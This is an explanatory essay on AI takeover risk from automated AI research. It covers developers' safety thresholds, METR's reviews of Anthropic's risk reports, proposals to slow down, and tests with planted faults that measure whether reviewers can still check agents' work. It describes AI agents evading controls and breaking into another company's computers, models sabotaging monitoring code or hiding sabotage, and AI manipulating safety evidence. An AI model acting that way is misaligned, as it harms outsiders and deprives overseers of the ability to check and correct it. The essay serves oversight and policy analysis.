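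Losing the ability to check agents' work is the most closely connected to takeover, and it could happen before any of the others. Agents that do a tenth of the research could do serious harm if that tenth included the code for monitoring other agents. Researchers can measure this loss without waiting for an accident. Suppose testers plant 100 faults in agents' work every quarter. Reviewers find 95 of them in the first quarter but only 60 a year later, when the agents are producing three times as much work. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, and occur at the same rate as before, 24 times as many now get through, because there are three times as many faults and reviewers miss 40% of them instead of 5%. The test would underestimate how many get through if a capable model hid its sabotage better than the testers hid the planted faults.

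A company can safely go quickly if it can check its agents' work, but without that ability it is in danger even at today's pace.

### What the companies' frameworks require

The leading developers have written such thresholds into voluntary safety frameworks. The table gives the key wording from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, and from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

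| Threshold | Wording | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress", plausibly in large part because of automation | Ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs, alignment assessments, stronger testing of safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |
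| OpenAI, High self-improvement | The effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | The model is "capable of recursively self improving", shown by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

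The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two similar levels. One is reached when AI substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The other is reached when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. At both levels, the framework calls for stronger protection of the model's weights and a safety review that also covers large-scale use inside the company.

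Anthropic's doubling refers to progress in the models, not staff productivity, which makes it a demanding standard for AI research assistants to meet. The policy gives the example of a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold. If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three times its usual pace on a logarithmic scale.

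Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy recommends that by then every developer be able to show that its model weights are safe from the best-resourced states, that even malicious insiders couldn't cause a catastrophe, and that its models are unlikely to cause one on their own. The policy explicitly counts the company's chief executive as an insider, so the recommendation covers takeover by a small group. Anthropic adds that much of the safety evidence could by then come from AI systems able to manipulate it, so developers should treat that evidence with great suspicion.

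But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay development when it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if the lead disappears. This is a reasonable response to competition, but it offers the least protection in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to neglect safety.

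A separate threshold in the same policy is closer to the takeover argument. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and give extensive access, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. If such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", a developer should have a strong argument that they won't. The threshold doesn't require research to speed up. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where models could influence how their successors are trained and tested.

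In a filing for its planned share sale on 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach its automated R&D threshold and that it had failed to identify past accelerations before they happened, according to the Romanian article *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment of 10 November. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

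OpenAI's Critical level is much further away. An acceleration like Anthropic's, to about twice the earlier pace, would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold one. OpenAI calls the fivefold measure a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the measure confirmed that it should halt. The other measure, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but the framework doesn't define it precisely. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects to this vagueness and to OpenAI certifying its own results. It notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

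On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach a Critical threshold, the one for cybersecurity. OpenAI had therefore not yet designated any model Critical for self-improvement. Astra's case is still informative because the 2025 framework prescribes the same response to both thresholds, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate standards.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August, while still assessing Astra, OpenAI went beyond its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. It also held back its largest planned run and kept many Astra projects on hold until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI then released the model with stronger safeguards. The threshold did lead OpenAI to delay major work, but OpenAI itself set the standard for resuming it. Outside experts had already disagreed about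 where the threshold was. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) that if the attack on Hugging Face wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain its threshold much better.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it is to judge such thresholds, even with good access. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

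Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic's staff judged what the model could do. METR objected to Anthropic counting the missing answer as a negative one, and also to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

The other criticism is that the report overlooked how research could accelerate before full automation. It applies to any argument that treats full automation as the start of the danger, because faster research could add to the risk before any model could replace the staff. The report's reasoning left this out, although Anthropic's policy already counted a doubling of the pace as a threshold.

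METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of what it learned after the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This evidence is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but the process is less reassuring because nobody can have such evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

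Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response. METR published an updated review covering those changes alongside the original, and expected the public report to follow. METR also recommended a larger survey with more precise answers, and evidence that would give earlier warning.

In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, after a much closer investigation with access to a private version of the text. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had denied in August. Models can cross the threshold while posing little immediate danger, since it is meant to give warning. But a warning is much less useful if the company recognises it months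 late, particularly if progress is speeding up.

### Takeover without automated research, and the reverse

A takeover might not require automated AI research. AI could gain dangerous influence through wide use in governments and armies, even if its capabilities didn't improve quickly. Anthropic suggests that even if people keep setting the direction of research, governments could use highly productive AI to watch whole populations, or to run influence operations tailored to each individual. A ruler who did this would need reliable AI workers, but they wouldn't have to be able to do AI research.

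OpenAI's agents also broke into another company's computers in July, while people still directed OpenAI's research. The attack is evidence that AI systems can evade controls and harm outsiders without a research feedback loop. It is weak evidence about takeover, because breaking into computers is far easier than holding power over people who are trying to take it back.

Automated research might also never lead to a takeover. According to Anthropic's essay, models could prove well aligned and discover safety techniques that people have missed or, if they found none, be wise enough to halt development. Better AI could also help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. Chan and colleagues compare the possible result to nuclear deterrence, in which dangerous capabilities spread but nobody dares to use them, though they note that scholars dispute whether nuclear weapons had this effect.

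Institutions and the physical world could also make it harder to turn a lead in AI research into power over society. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. Many employers will take years to give AI agents important responsibilities.

But slow adoption protects society unevenly. AI companies, where sabotage of the next model would take place, are adopting their own agents faster than almost anyone. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI are also slow to respond to it. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law and AI progress is five times as fast as it is today, AI will have made ten years' worth of progress at today's pace by the time the law passes. Slow adoption therefore makes it harder for AI to turn capability into power, but it also makes capability more likely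 to outrun oversight.

### Where developers propose to slow down

In September 2026, Chan, Winter, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others judged that AI research was likely approaching the point where it accelerates by itself. That threshold concerns only the pace of research. Control of AI systems could fail before or after it is reached, so their conclusion is a reason to prepare but doesn't indicate when a takeover might happen.

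Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", using the term more loosely than Anthropic's June essay did. He argued that the time to slow down comes well before AI replaces researchers, and called for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination on the pace of progress and international cooperation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

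A slowdown needs a trigger that rivals can verify. Anthropic argued in a June essay that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and that several leading developers in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Verification would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic also conceded that a pause could make everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

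Companies can still slow down on their own. Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says is unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). On the fourth candidate threshold, Anthropic wrote in its November filing that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. It is considering a policy change to preserve human control over that work. OpenAI has a similar aim. Its September *Building standards for the next phase of AI* describes a plan to build an automated researcher while finding ways to keep people involved.

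On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed a threshold based on whether people can still check the work. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safeguards improved. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show that it could monitor its models reliably, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. In an essay eight days earlier, Pachocki had asked developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring needed before each step, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

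This is a better basis for a takeover threshold than the speed of research, but OpenAI would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. According to InfoCom, Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning, and at hiding its plans, while its perplexity stayed the same. Tests with planted sabotage would measure the loss of control more directly, and companies could run them on every new model, whatever its perplexity.
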